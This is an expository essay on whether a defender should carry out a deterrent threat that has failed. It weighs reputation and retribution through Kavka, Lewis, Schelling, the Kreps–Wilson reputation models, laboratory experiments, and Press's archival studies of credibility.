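# Reputation and retribution as reasons to carry out a deterrent threat that has failed

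## The choice that remains after a deterrent threat has failed

A deterrent threat is a declared intention to punish someone if they do a specified thing, made to stop them from doing it. Governments threaten sanctions against states that test weapons, allies threaten war against anyone who attacks one of them, and nuclear powers threaten to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Slantchev points out in *National Security Strategy* (2014) that a threat burdens its maker only when it fails, unlike a promise, which has to be kept when it works. If the opponent goes ahead anyway, the threatener has to decide whether to carry out the threatened punishment, a step called execution. Strategists such as Thomas Schelling worked on this problem early in the Cold War, and philosophers began studying it seriously in the 1970s and 1980s, usually with nuclear weapons in mind.

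Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the defender loses 50 if attacked, and loses another 10 in trade, casualties or the risk of further fighting if it punishes the attacker. The attacker gains 20 if the attack goes unpunished and ends up 30 worse off if the defender punishes it. The attacker first decides whether to attack, and the defender has a decision to make only if the attack comes.

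| What happens | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no execution | −50 | +20 |
| Attack, then execution | −60 | −30 |

After the attack, the outcome in the top row is no longer possible. The defender must choose between −50 for not carrying out the threat and −60 for carrying it out. The loss of 50 from the attack appears in both rows, so it gives no reason to prefer either, and the rows would still differ by 10 if that loss were 5,000. On these figures, carrying out the threat leaves the defender 10 worse off unless it brings about something that the table leaves out and that is worth more than 10.

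The attacker can do the same calculation in advance. An attacker who expects the defender to accept −50 rather than carry out the threat expects to gain 20, and so attacks. If the attacker believes the defender will carry out the threat with probability p, the attack is worth 20(1 − p) − 30p, or 20 − 50p, which is negative when p is above 0.4. To deter the attack, the defender therefore has to convince the attacker that there is a more than 40% chance of an act that the defender will have no apparent reason to perform.

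Before the attack, though, the defender has a strong reason to intend to retaliate. Without a threat, the attack is certain and the defender loses 50. If a sincere threat, one the defender really would carry out, fails one time in ten, the average loss is a tenth of 60, or 6. A sincere threat is worth making even if it works only slightly more than one time in six. The philosophical literature starts from an oddity in this reasoning. The defender forms the intention because of its effect on the opponent, and once the opponent has attacked, the intention has failed to have that effect. Kroon writes in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that retaliation then serves "no useful purpose since it comes only after deterrence has failed".

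A defender can try to escape the predicament by giving up the choice. Slantchev describes several ways of doing so, from delegating the decision to someone keener on punishment to building a system that retaliates automatically. Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet rockets would fly automatically in a military confrontation over Berlin. In trade policy, many countries have set procedures that impose import tariffs on another country's subsidised exports. False alarms are much more dangerous with weapons. A warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to a falling satellite, so governments generally require a person to approve retaliation, and that person still has to choose between the bottom two rows.

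### Kavka's special deterrent situation

The philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated the hardest version of this choice. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, called it a special deterrent situation, and he restated it, with one change, in a later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). An agent is in such a situation when he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to form a real intention to respond with a punishment that would harm innocent people.
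2. Having that intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The harms on both sides are very large, and a weighing of harms and probabilities comes out substantially in favour of having the intention.
4. If the offence happened all the same, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the punishment.

Kavka changed only the third condition. In 1978 he required the threatened harm to be about as large as the harm of the offence, or smaller. His later wording allows a punishment much worse than the offence if the threat is likely enough to work.

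Kavka's example is a superpower, nation N, that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against a nuclear attack by its rival. N does not dare to bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. If the rival nevertheless destroyed N in a surprise attack, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the world after the war. It would also kill many millions of innocent people, set back the recovery of the whole world, and perhaps add enough fallout to finish off the human race. Kavka counts punishing the guilty as a reason to retaliate, but holds that the reasons against it defeat it.

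Kavka thought that people rarely face such a choice, because the first condition holds only where a bluff would probably fail. This happens when the defender lies badly, decides by committee, or faces a shrewd opponent who knows the defender well. In most conflicts bluffing is promising, and a defender who can bluff does not need to form the terrible intention to carry out the threat.

Kavka's example also rules out reputation as a justification for retaliating, and this limit matters more for the question of whether to carry out the threat. Following through seems sensible to people because they are used to repeated threats, such as the state's threat of criminal punishment, where letting one offender go may embolden the next. In a special deterrent situation, however, Kavka notes that such long-range effects are "by definition, either absent or outweighed". Conclusions about nation N therefore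 do not apply to a government that expects to deal with the same opponents for decades, and that government's habits do not show what N should do.

### When retaliation has a purpose

David Lewis agreed with Kavka that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil, but he thought hardly any real deterrence involved this paradox. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) argues that the paradox disappears if forming the intention was a mistake, say because it was too dangerous or because better means were available. It also disappears if retaliation would be right on its own merits when the time came. Retaliation might serve a genuine end, have some chance of doing so, or foreseeably seem useful at the moment of decision. Lewis adds that the defender can arrange for this beforehand, "as when one stakes one's reputation" to make the threat more credible.

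Staking a reputation changes the middle row of the table. Slantchev gives the examples of Kuwait and West Berlin, which the United States might not have thought worth a costly war for the sake of their inhabitants. An American government that treated their defence as a test of its word was comparing the losses from fighting with the loss of the territory plus later losses to other opponents who concluded that it would not fight. If doing nothing brings expected later losses of 15, a defender who holds back ends at −65, while one who punishes avoids those losses and ends at −60. The break-even rule builds on this comparison and is met when carrying out a threat prevents more losses from later attacks than it inflicts on the defender.

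The reputational argument for carrying out the threat is somewhat circular, since the defender helped create the loss it now cites as its reason. The loss may still be real, because a person who publicly stakes his good name on an outcome can lose it. Slantchev is cautious about whether the later losses would follow. The parties have to care enough about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time, and a reputation earned in one place has to carry over into related areas. He calls these conditions "pretty difficult to achieve".

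Lewis also had other ends in mind. A counterattack might destroy missiles that the enemy has not yet fired, or end the war. Those are good reasons for using force, but they are defensive and would hold equally well if nobody had ever issued a threat. The two remaining reasons, reputation and retribution, are reasons for punishing as such. Retribution is punishment justified by what the offender deserves, whatever its later effects.

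A retributive argument appeals to the 50 in the table that dropped out of the defender's calculation because no later act could change it. It holds that the attacker did this and deserves to suffer for it. The argument does not depend on any future benefit, so the absence of one does not refute it. It does require that the punishment reach people who deserve it, and a mere desire for revenge cannot meet that requirement. Kavka imagines a defender who wants serious offenders to suffer and is utterly indifferent to the other members of the offender's group. Retaliation is a perfectly effective means to this defender's end, so it raises no puzzle about rationality, but the moral objection to harming the bystanders is as strong as before.

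David Gauthier instead argued that if it was rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, taking into account the chance that the threat would fail, then it is rational to carry it out. MacIntosh (1991) sets out this argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the intention and condemn the retaliation. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) later withdrew his claim for threats that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if carried out, but he still defended carrying out a threat under a general policy that leaves the threatener better off than having no such policy.

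### What a punishment could still influence

General deterrence discourages challenges before a crisis begins, while immediate deterrence discourages a particular attack during a crisis. Once the attack has come, immediate deterrence has failed for that attack, and punishment cannot change that. A defender who carries out the threat to influence later opponents might still strengthen general deterrence or enter the next crisis in a better position. That crisis may follow quickly if the attacker is already considering a second attack.

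Resolve is how much loss or risk an actor will accept to get its way on an issue. It depends on both the actor and the issue, so a government that may accept ruin to hold its capital may accept almost no loss to hold a distant island. An actor's reputation for resolve is what others believe about its resolve because of its past actions. A belief based on counting its tanks is an estimate of its power rather than part of its reputation.

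A reputation for honesty is what others believe, based on an actor's record, about whether its statements of intent are true. An actor can have a reputation for honesty without having one for resolve, and vice versa. A government that says it will not fight for the island, and then does not, has been honest but has shown little resolve over the island. One that fights hard without any warning has shown resolve but given no evidence about its honesty. A government that threatens war over the island and then does not fight risks both reputations, and the damage to each may spread differently. Observers who conclude that it cared little for the island learn little about its resolve over the capital, but those who conclude that its threats are empty may also discount what it says about the capital.

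### A sanctions threat, an attack on an ally, a destroyed state

In a first example, a government warns a neighbour that it will cut off trade and aid if the neighbour tests a missile, and the neighbour tests one anyway. Sanctions would hurt the government's own exporters, by an amount that officials can estimate fairly well. The two governments will have other disputes to settle in the coming years, and other states that might want missiles can see how the government responds. Much of the hardship from sanctions would fall on people in the neighbouring country who had no say in the test.

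The stakes are higher when a hostile army seizes a strip of territory from an ally the defender has promised to fight for, then halts. Kavka observes that deterrence theorists worry a good deal about strikes on an ally, or limited strikes on the state itself, because retaliation would invite counter-retaliation. The loss of 10 in the table then stands for a gamble. A nineteen-in-twenty chance of losing 5 and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 105 average out at 10, but a cabinet may reasonably feel very differently about that gamble than about a certain loss of 10. But the defender also survives, so its reputation for keeping its word could matter later, and its remaining allies have good reason to care whether it does.

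Retaliation by nation N after the attack would be final retaliation, meaning retaliation by a state so badly destroyed that it has nothing left to protect. For such a state the extra loss of 10 shrinks towards zero, and nearly all the harm of carrying out the threat falls on other people. Retaliators who cared nothing for foreigners would not be acting against their own ends, which is why Kavka finds a moral problem here even where strategists see no problem of rationality. Lewis doubted that anyone could knowingly be in this position. A commander-in-chief would know that there had been many nuclear explosions, and roughly where some of them had been, but he would be far from knowing whether he still had a country. A real commander would probably face an uncertain mixture of final retaliation and a desperate attempt at defence.

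### The questions a judge has to answer

Someone judging whether to carry out a failed threat can save work by first asking who will be watching. The audience may include the attacker, other potential attackers and the defender's allies, but only those who could later challenge or rely on the defender matter. If there are none, reputation gives no reason to carry out the threat, however impressive the punishment would be.

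If there are observers, they might judge the defender's next threat by the defender's record, or by its power and the interests it has at stake when the next crisis comes. In the second case, the punishment would change little in their minds. Historians and political scientists have looked for evidence of which they do, and a defender who assumes the answer risks other people's lives as well as its own.

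Carrying out the threat may do more harm than it prevents, even if other potential attackers notice the punishment and draw the intended conclusion, because they may be planning only a few attacks or minor ones.

Whoever made the threat must also ask whether the people who would suffer deserve it, whatever the answers to the other questions. If no one is left to learn from the punishment, desert is the only remaining reason to carry it out. Even if the punishment would teach its lesson easily and effectively, the harm may fall on the wrong people, which was Lewis's complaint about nuclear vengeance. A government that could prevent ten later missile tests with one embargo would still have to consider whether the workers who lost their wages had any part in the first test.

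## Working out what a reputation for following through is worth

Schelling made the best-known reputational argument for carrying out a failed threat. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he wrote that American threats were interdependent, and that the United States had to react in one place so that the Soviet Union would believe it would react in another. He thought the thirty thousand American deaths in the Korean War were "undoubtedly worth it" because Soviet expectations about American behaviour were among the country's most valuable assets.

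Critics have read this as a general law, under which a state that backs down anywhere loses credibility everywhere. *Selling Schelling Short*, an article prompted by the 2013 debate over American threats against Syria, argues that Schelling meant something narrower. He wrote in *Arms and Influence* that keeping face is sometimes worth some loss or risk, but not always. In his earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the value of a reputation depends on the bargaining situation. A union that negotiates with many employers can argue that a concession would hurt its position in other talks, but a management with one plant and one union has no comparable argument. When the same two parties expect to bargain again, what each does now affects its reputation with the other. The Cold War was a contest of this kind, so on this reading Schelling's remarks about Moscow apply his theory to one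 case. The reading is plausible but charitable, and *Selling Schelling Short* concedes that the general logic in *Arms and Influence* is hard to separate from its Cold War setting.

Staking a reputation also differs from defending it afterwards. A defender who points to other disputes before an attack is trying to convince the present opponent that it would lose a lot by backing down, and this may work even if nobody in those other disputes is paying attention. After an attack, the reputational value of punishing depends on how much it would change later opponents' behaviour.

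### The break-even rule

Suppose the defender expects to meet n later opponents, one after another, each with one chance to attack. Each will attack with probability q0 if the defender does not punish the present attack, and with probability q1 if it does. The defender loses L from each attack and would lose c now by carrying out the threat.

Later losses count for less than present ones. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a loss one encounter away, d² is the weight on a loss two encounters away, and so on. At d = 0.9, the defender either cares 90% as much about the next encounter as about this one, or thinks there is a 10% chance after each encounter that there won't be another.

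If the defender holds back, it expects to lose q0 × L × d to the first later opponent, q0 × L × d² to the second, and so on. If it punishes, q1 replaces q0 throughout and the defender also pays c. Subtracting one total from the other gives the condition for punishing:

c < (q0 − q1) × L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

The right-hand side is the discounted value of the later attacks that the punishment prevents. If c = 10, L = 8, q0 = 0.5, q1 = 0.3 and d = 0.9, punishment prevents an average of 0.2 attacks per later opponent, worth 1.6 before discounting.

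| Later opponents | Value of attacks prevented | Carry out a threat that costs 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 9.4 | No |
| 15 | 11.4 | Yes |
| Endless series | 14.4 | Yes |

Punishment becomes worthwhile at the twelfth opponent. Small errors can also change the answer. With ten opponents, punishment would be justified if it lowered the chance of attack by 0.22 but not if it lowered it by 0.20, and no government knows such a figure to two decimal places. Patience matters as much. If d were 0.8, even an endless series of opponents would bring a benefit of only 6.4.

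The difference between q0 and q1 is much harder to estimate than c or L, and political scientists disagree about how large it is. Schelling's claim that threats are interdependent means that q0 is larger than q1. His bargaining situations help to decide whom to count in n, which includes the same opponent at its next opportunity and others in a similar position who are watching.

### The chain-store paradox

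The rule takes the two probabilities as given, so it doesn't explain why a later opponent should care what the defender did to somebody else. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten argued that fully informed and fully rational opponents would not care.

Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain then either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. The chain is the defender, opening a shop is the attack, and the price war is carrying out the threat. Kreps and Wilson (1982) assign simple payoffs to this game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. The defender gets *a* (greater than 1) when an opponent stays out, 0 when it lets an attack pass, and −1 when it punishes one. The opponent gets 0 if it stays out, *b* (between 0 and 1) if it attacks and goes unpunished, and *b* − 1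 if it attacks and is punished.

Suppose there are twenty opponents. When the twentieth attacks, there are no later opponents to deter, so the defender gets 0 from letting the attack pass and −1 from punishing it, and lets it pass. The twentieth opponent foresees this and attacks, whatever happened before. Punishing the nineteenth therefore cannot deter the twentieth, and the nineteenth, who can also see this, attacks as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth and so on back to the first, so every opponent attacks and the defender never punishes.

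Selten called the result a paradox because he found it more natural that the chain would fight early rivals and give way only near the end. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still be certain that the chain would not fight, because no contrary evidence can change its prediction. Selten's argument sets both q0 and q1 to 1 in the break-even rule, so the benefit of punishing is zero however many opponents remain.

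The argument does not apply to an endless series, because there is no last opponent from which to reason backwards. Milgrom and Roberts show that a credible threat is then easy to construct, but that many other outcomes are also consistent with rational play, including some in which the threat deters nobody.

### A small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson kept the finite series and changed what the opponents know. In their model, there is a small probability p that the defender is "strong", meaning that it prefers punishing an attack to letting it pass. Otherwise the defender is "weak" and has Selten's payoffs. Only the defender knows which it is, but each opponent sees everything that happened earlier.

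A strong defender always punishes, so a single failure to punish shows that the defender is weak. From then on, Selten's argument applies and every opponent attacks. A weak defender that punishes is pretending to be strong, and the opponents take this into account.

A weak defender will not punish the last opponent, so an attack brings that opponent b with probability 1 − p and b − 1 with probability p, an average of b − p. The last opponent stays out if p is above b.

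With two opponents left, a weak defender has a reason to punish the first, since that might deter the second. Suppose p is below b. If a weak defender always punished, the last opponent would learn nothing from a punishment, the belief would stay at p, and the last opponent would attack anyway. If a weak defender never punished, a punishment would prove the defender strong, so a weak one would gain by punishing too. Since neither strategy can last, the weak defender punishes some of the time, just often enough that a punishment raises the belief to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given evidence, the overall chance of punishment, from either kind of defender, must then be p/b. The first opponent gains by attacking only if that chance is below b, that is, only if p is below b².

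Repeating the step multiplies the threshold by b for each further opponent. With n opponents left, counting the present one, the present one stays out if p is above bⁿ. For b = 0.5 and n = 10, the threshold is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. This is consistent with Kreps and Wilson's remark that a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a strong defender keeps an opponent out when more than ten stages remain. At that chance, even a weak defender punishes for certain with eleven opponents left. With ten left, the overall chance of punishment is about 51%, just above the 50% needed to make an attack unprofitable.

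Kreps and Wilson also trace a game in which p starts at 0.1 and b is 0.5. The chances of punishment below follow from their formulas.

| Opponents left, counting this one | Belief that the defender is strong | Chance that an attack meets punishment | What the opponent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 1.00 | Stays out |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Stays out |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Attacks |
| 2, if the defender punished the last attack | 0.25 | 0.50 | Either |
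| 1, if it punished again | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

In this game, no opponent attacks until only three are left. The earlier ones stay out, even though they have seen no punishments, because they know that even a weak defender would punish them to protect its reputation with the rest. Once the attacks start, each punishment makes the defender look more likely to be strong, but having fewer opponents left offsets that gain.

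In the early rounds the difference between q0 and q1 is as large as it can be, because a weak defender that lets an attack pass is certain to be attacked by everyone afterwards, while one that punishes deters everyone until near the end. Only an extremely impatient defender would hold back. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak defender gives in at once if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1). The break-even rule gives the same figure, because below that threshold an endless future worth a per encounter has a present value of less than 1, the cost of one punishment.

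Milgrom and Roberts started from a different kind of doubt and reached similar conclusions in a companion article in the same issue. In their model, a normal firm always loses by fighting a single rival, but rivals think there is a small chance that the firm follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. A normal firm can then profit by acting as though it followed the aggressive rule. A reputation is worth more to a firm that expects to use it more often and discounts the future less, so such a firm will give up more profit to get one. As the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but the fear of one can still keep rivals out.

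The doubt can instead be about what other opponents know. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that the threat could still work even if every opponent knew the defender was weak, as long as each was unsure whether the others knew. Each opponent would then have to worry that the defender would make an example of it to deter the others.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any result from this kind of theory by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they noted that game theory provides no rule for choosing it. They also admitted that their model makes reputation more valuable by letting a single lapse destroy it. The models show that punishing for the sake of reputation can be rational, but whether it is rational in a given case depends on what the opponents believe, which the theory takes as given.

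A second model in the same paper makes punishment look more dangerous. One defender meets one opponent repeatedly, and each is unsure whether the other is the kind that never gives way. Both have a reputation to protect, so the opponent may keep attacking and the defender may keep punishing, each hoping the other will give up first, while both lose in every round. Kreps and Wilson compare it to a game of chicken. If only one side expects many more encounters, the other has little reason to hold out, much as Schelling's single-plant management has little with which to counter the union. Two governments that expect to face each other for decades have the most reason to guard their reputations, and in this model they are also the most likely to fight a long and damaging contest over them.

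### Laboratory tests

Economists began testing these models in the 1980s, in experiments where players' earnings depended on their choices. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a game in which a borrower met eight lenders in turn. Each lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who got one either repaid it or kept the money. Most borrowers earned more in any single round by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repayment the better choice. Lenders knew the odds of meeting a borrower of this kind. According to the theory, ordinary borrowers will repay at first, so that lenders think they may be one of the few who prefer to repay, and will default more and more often towards the end.

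After many repetitions of the eight-round game, people played roughly as the theory predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and later into the game. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the extra repayments by assuming that lenders already held a "homemade" belief that another 17% of borrowers would repay regardless of what the experimenters paid them.

This repair failed when the payoffs changed. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. The homemade beliefs that fitted the first experiment did not fit theirs. A model that misjudges the effect of changing the payoffs is a poor guide to what happens when carrying out a threat becomes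 worse for whoever made it.

Repaying loans also differs considerably from punishing attacks. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game itself over eight rounds. Weak defenders often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had included no strong defenders. This supports the general idea that people will punish at a loss to influence later opponents, though the experiment contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's detailed predictions.

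Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, varied the number of opponents, the n of the break-even rule. Defenders at Princeton University's laboratory faced either four or eight entrants, and everyone knew that a third of the defenders were committed, meaning that they gained by fighting. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it let the entrant in and 70 if it fought. It lost 90 points by fighting rather than letting an entrant in, and gained 140 for each later entrant who stayed out instead of being let in. An uncommitted defender who fights the first entrant and accommodates any later ones therefore comes out ahead if the fight prevents, on average, about two thirds of one later entry. This requires each later entrant's chance of entering to fall by about 9 percentage points if seven are still to come, or about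 21 percentage points if three are.

The equilibrium model predicted that with eight entrants nobody would enter in the first three rounds, and that an uncommitted defender would fight anyone who did. But most uncommitted defenders gave way to the first entrant, and they did so more often with eight entrants than with four, although the larger number gave them more reason to fight. In the four-entrant game, more than 80% of the entrants who moved first chose to enter, compared with a prediction of about 36%. Later in both games, uncommitted defenders kept fighting until the second-to-last round, when too few rounds remained to justify it.

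Reputations still formed, as entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it than entrants who had not, which in this setting makes q0 larger than q1. In a one-round version with no later entrants, uncommitted defenders fought only 8% of the time, so a taste for fighting explains little of what happened in the longer games. Practice helped a little, and one player who advised weak defenders to fight in the first round added, "It took a while to figure out". But after four repetitions, uncommitted defenders facing eight entrants still gave way to the first about half the time.

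Some of the players who always gave way said they picked the option worth 160 points because it was the larger number on the screen. They had ignored the later rounds. Tingley and Walter warn that students in a laboratory cannot show what state leaders will do, and leaders have advisers and more time to think. But the students had a much easier problem, because they knew the number of opponents, the value of every outcome and the share of committed defenders. A government considering punishment knows none of these exactly.

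### How the calculation goes wrong

Opponents learn nothing from a punishment that every kind of defender would have carried out. Suppose they think there is a 0.1 chance that they face a strong defender, meaning one who always punishes. If weak defenders never punish, one punishment raises that estimate to 1. If weak defenders punish a third of the time, it rises to 0.25, and if they always punish, it stays at 0.1. A government that fights back when an enemy attacks its capital reveals little about whether it would fight for a distant island, because almost any government would defend its capital.

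Such a punishment may still be worthwhile. In the early rounds of Kreps and Wilson's game, both kinds of defender punish, so punishing leaves the belief unchanged, but restraint would reduce it to zero. All the benefit of punishing comes from avoiding that fall. A defender can see this benefit only by comparing opponents' opinions after punishment with what they would be after restraint, rather than with what they were before the attack. Opinions after restraint are hard to predict when nobody expected it, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after an event that was given zero probability. Kreps and Wilson assume that opponents take restraint as proof of weakness. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, though not every alternative would sustain their result. Outside the model, opponents may attribute restraint to the circumstances, in which case the defender has lost c to prevent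 a conclusion that nobody would have drawn.

A defender can also overvalue its reputation by counting opponents who will never come. The last opponent in a series knows that a weak defender has no further use for a reputation, so it stays out only if it thinks the defender is probably willing to punish for its own sake. Pretending to be willing to punish stops being worthwhile before then, and in the example above opponents begin to attack with three still to go. A real defender seldom knows which opponent is the last, which helps it. But the benefit of a reputation still shrinks as the likely number of later encounters falls, and in final retaliation that number is zero.

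The break-even rule also counts the defender's loss from only one punishment. In the worked example, three in ten later opponents attack even after seeing the defender punish. If the defender lets those attacks go, it may lose the reputation it has just gained. If it punishes each of them, at a loss of 10 each time, it loses an average of 0.3 × (8 + 10), or 5.4, per later opponent, while a defender who never punished would lose 0.5 × 8, or 4. Always punishing therefore leads to greater losses than never punishing, however long the series lasts. This problem hardly arises in Kreps and Wilson's model, because deterrence is complete until near the end and the defender rarely has to punish. Where threats deter only some opponents, the calculation should include the losses from the later punishments needed to keep the reputation.

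The last problem is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a defender punished. It may have retaliated in secret, or announced sanctions and then failed to enforce them. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who meets an endless series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player may be committed to a policy or only imitating someone who is. The short-lived players see only a noisy signal of what it did, such as a result that is more likely if it kept to the policy but possible either way. They proved that if the long-lived player would not choose the policy without a reputation to protect, later players almost certainly learn in the end whether it is committed or imitating, so the imitation cannot last.

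When opponents see only imperfect signals of what a player does, a good reputation leads to its own decline. Suppose a bad signal is three times as likely to come from an imitator as from a committed player. If opponents think the two equally probable, one bad signal cuts their confidence that the player is committed from 50% to 25%. If they are already 99% sure, the same signal lowers their confidence only to about 97%. An imitator with an excellent reputation can therefore occasionally spare itself the burden of following the policy and lose almost no reputation each time. As Cripps and colleagues explain, these small lapses add up until opponents can tell from the signals that the player is an imitator. When everyone can see every action, the first lapse reveals the imitator at once, and the fear of this can sustain a reputation permanently.

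Their result concerns the long run, so the benefits can still be large at the start, but the gap between q0 and q1 should narrow over time. If the gap in the worked example shrank by a tenth with each encounter, the benefit from fifteen later opponents would fall from 11.4 to about 7.3, and even an endless series would bring only 7.6. The punishment, which looked worthwhile before, would then never recover its cost of 10.

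The possibility of error can also protect a defender. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, analysed players who know that actions sometimes go wrong, as when a borrower's cheque gets lost in the post. A lender may then give more time to a borrower with a good record but not to one with a bad record, so a single apparent lapse no longer decides how the lender responds. When Schmidt fitted this and rival models to the lending experiments, some of them matched the data well, but the amount of error or homemade belief they needed varied between experiments.

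Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing opponents' doubt about what kind of player they face. For a state, a change of government might do this, because opponents would have reason to wonder whether the new leaders are tougher than the old. But they would also have reason to disregard punishments that the old leaders carried out.

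## Checking whether leaders consult an opponent's past: the archives

If opponents ignore a defender's record, q0 equals q1 in the break-even rule and a punishment deters nobody later. The students in Tingley and Walter's laboratory did pay attention to the record, but they had little other information. A government that receives a threat can also consider the threatener's military strength and what is at stake.

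In *What Causes Credibility?* (2001), the political scientist Daryl Press used government archives to test two competing explanations of how officials judge threats. He later developed them in a book, *Calculating Credibility* (2005). According to past actions theory, people believe or doubt a threat depending on whether the threatener kept its earlier commitments. Press defends what he calls current calculus theory, according to which they look at the threatener's present power and interests. On this view, they will believe even a habitual bluffer if it threatens to fight for something vital and has an army capable of carrying out the threat. They will also doubt a threat of costly war over something trivial, even from a state that has always kept its word.

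### What each theory predicts in private

Public statements are poor evidence for either theory, because a leader who wants support for a war has reason to call the enemy a bluffer whether or not he believes it. Records of what officials told each other are better evidence, and they should differ depending on which theory is right.

| What to look for | Past actions theory | Current calculus theory |
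|---|---|---|
| Reasons officials give for a prediction | The opponent kept or broke its word before | The opponent's forces and what it has at stake |
| Credibility after an unfulfilled threat | Falls | Stays the same unless power or interests change |
| Credibility after the opponent grows stronger | Stays the same | Rises |

The top row concerns officials' reasoning, and the other two concern a trend in the opponent's credibility. To establish a trend, a researcher compares what the same government expected of the same opponent at different dates. If ministers dismiss a demand as a bluff one year and expect a war over it the next, the opponent's credibility has risen, and the researcher can check what changed in between. This comparison distinguishes between the theories only when the opponent's record improves while its power declines, or the reverse. If an opponent backs down while its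 army is shrinking, for example, both theories predict that its credibility will fall.

A researcher can also mistake officials' alarm for a belief that an opponent will carry out its threat. Suppose officials put the chance of this at 10%, and still do after new weapons raise the damage the opponent could do from 100 to 1,000. Their expected loss rises from 10 to 100, so they will probably hold more meetings and make more concessions, although they find the threat no more credible. The researcher therefore needs evidence of how likely officials thought the punishment was, as well as how much they feared it.

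### Germany's view of Britain and France

In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) examined German decisions in the crises before the Second World War. Britain and France let Germany send troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and annex Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, they agreed to let it take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Past actions theory implies that German leaders should have found British and French threats less credible after each concession.

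Press argues that German leaders did not judge Britain and France by their record of giving way. They believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted in Germany's favour. The later disbelief does little to show whether the record or the balance mattered, since both had worsened for the Allies by 1939. The earlier belief is better evidence for Press's argument, because German leaders still took Allied threats seriously after the Allies had given way over the Rhineland and Austria.

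Hitler's 1939 remark, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich," seems to contradict Press. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* reports Press's answer that assessments of the military balance drove much of the reasoning of Hitler and his generals. Hitler was also addressing his commanders shortly before the invasion of Poland and wanted them to be confident, so the remark may not show what had convinced him. But he evidently expected an argument from past conduct to influence professional soldiers. The German case supports Press on balance, though it doesn't show that the record of concessions had no influence.

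### Western views of the Soviet Union, 1958–62

The Soviet case is a better test because the theories predict opposite trends. In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, their enclave inside East Germany. He let the deadline pass, set another in 1961 and dropped that one too, so past actions theory predicts that Western officials would take Soviet threats less and less seriously. Soviet nuclear forces grew over the same years, so current calculus theory predicts that officials would take the threats more seriously.

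Using American and British archives, Press found that Soviet credibility grew between 1958 and 1962, despite years of unfulfilled Soviet threats. Officials did not judge the Soviet Union's credibility by its past behaviour. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers worried that the Soviet Union would respond to an attack on Cuba by moving against Berlin, although it had already backed away from two deadlines there.

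This is probably the strongest archival evidence against past actions theory, but past actions could still have had a smaller effect. Growing Soviet power may have hidden some of the damage from the broken threats. If the new missiles raised the perceived chance of Soviet action by 30 percentage points and the missed deadlines lowered it by 10, the archives would still show a rise of 20. By returning to the subject, Khrushchev may also have convinced Western officials that he cared about Berlin, while giving them reason to doubt his deadlines. In that case, the Soviet Union would have lost some of its reputation for honesty but kept its reputation for resolve.

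Khrushchev's threats also differ from a deterrent threat that has failed. He was demanding that the Western powers do something, which strategists call compellence, and he could postpone the demand without having suffered an attack. A defender who does nothing after an attack will find it harder to claim that the matter is still open. Observers might forgive a postponed ultimatum more easily than an unpunished invasion, but we cannot tell from the Berlin crises whether they would.

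Press concluded that countries should not fight to build a reputation for credibility. In *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Dartmouth College, he wrote that countries that fought wars for this purpose wasted money and thousands of lives. He qualified his underlying claim about credibility with the words "at least during crises", and much of the later argument is about that qualification.

### What Moscow learned from American retreats

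In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Ted Hopf studied how Soviet leaders interpreted American policy in the Third World between 1965 and 1990, a period that includes the defeat in Vietnam. If commitments were as interdependent as early deterrence theorists believed, that defeat should have led Soviet leaders to conclude that the United States was less likely to fight for its major allies. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) reports that Hopf found Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American actions in peripheral regions about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

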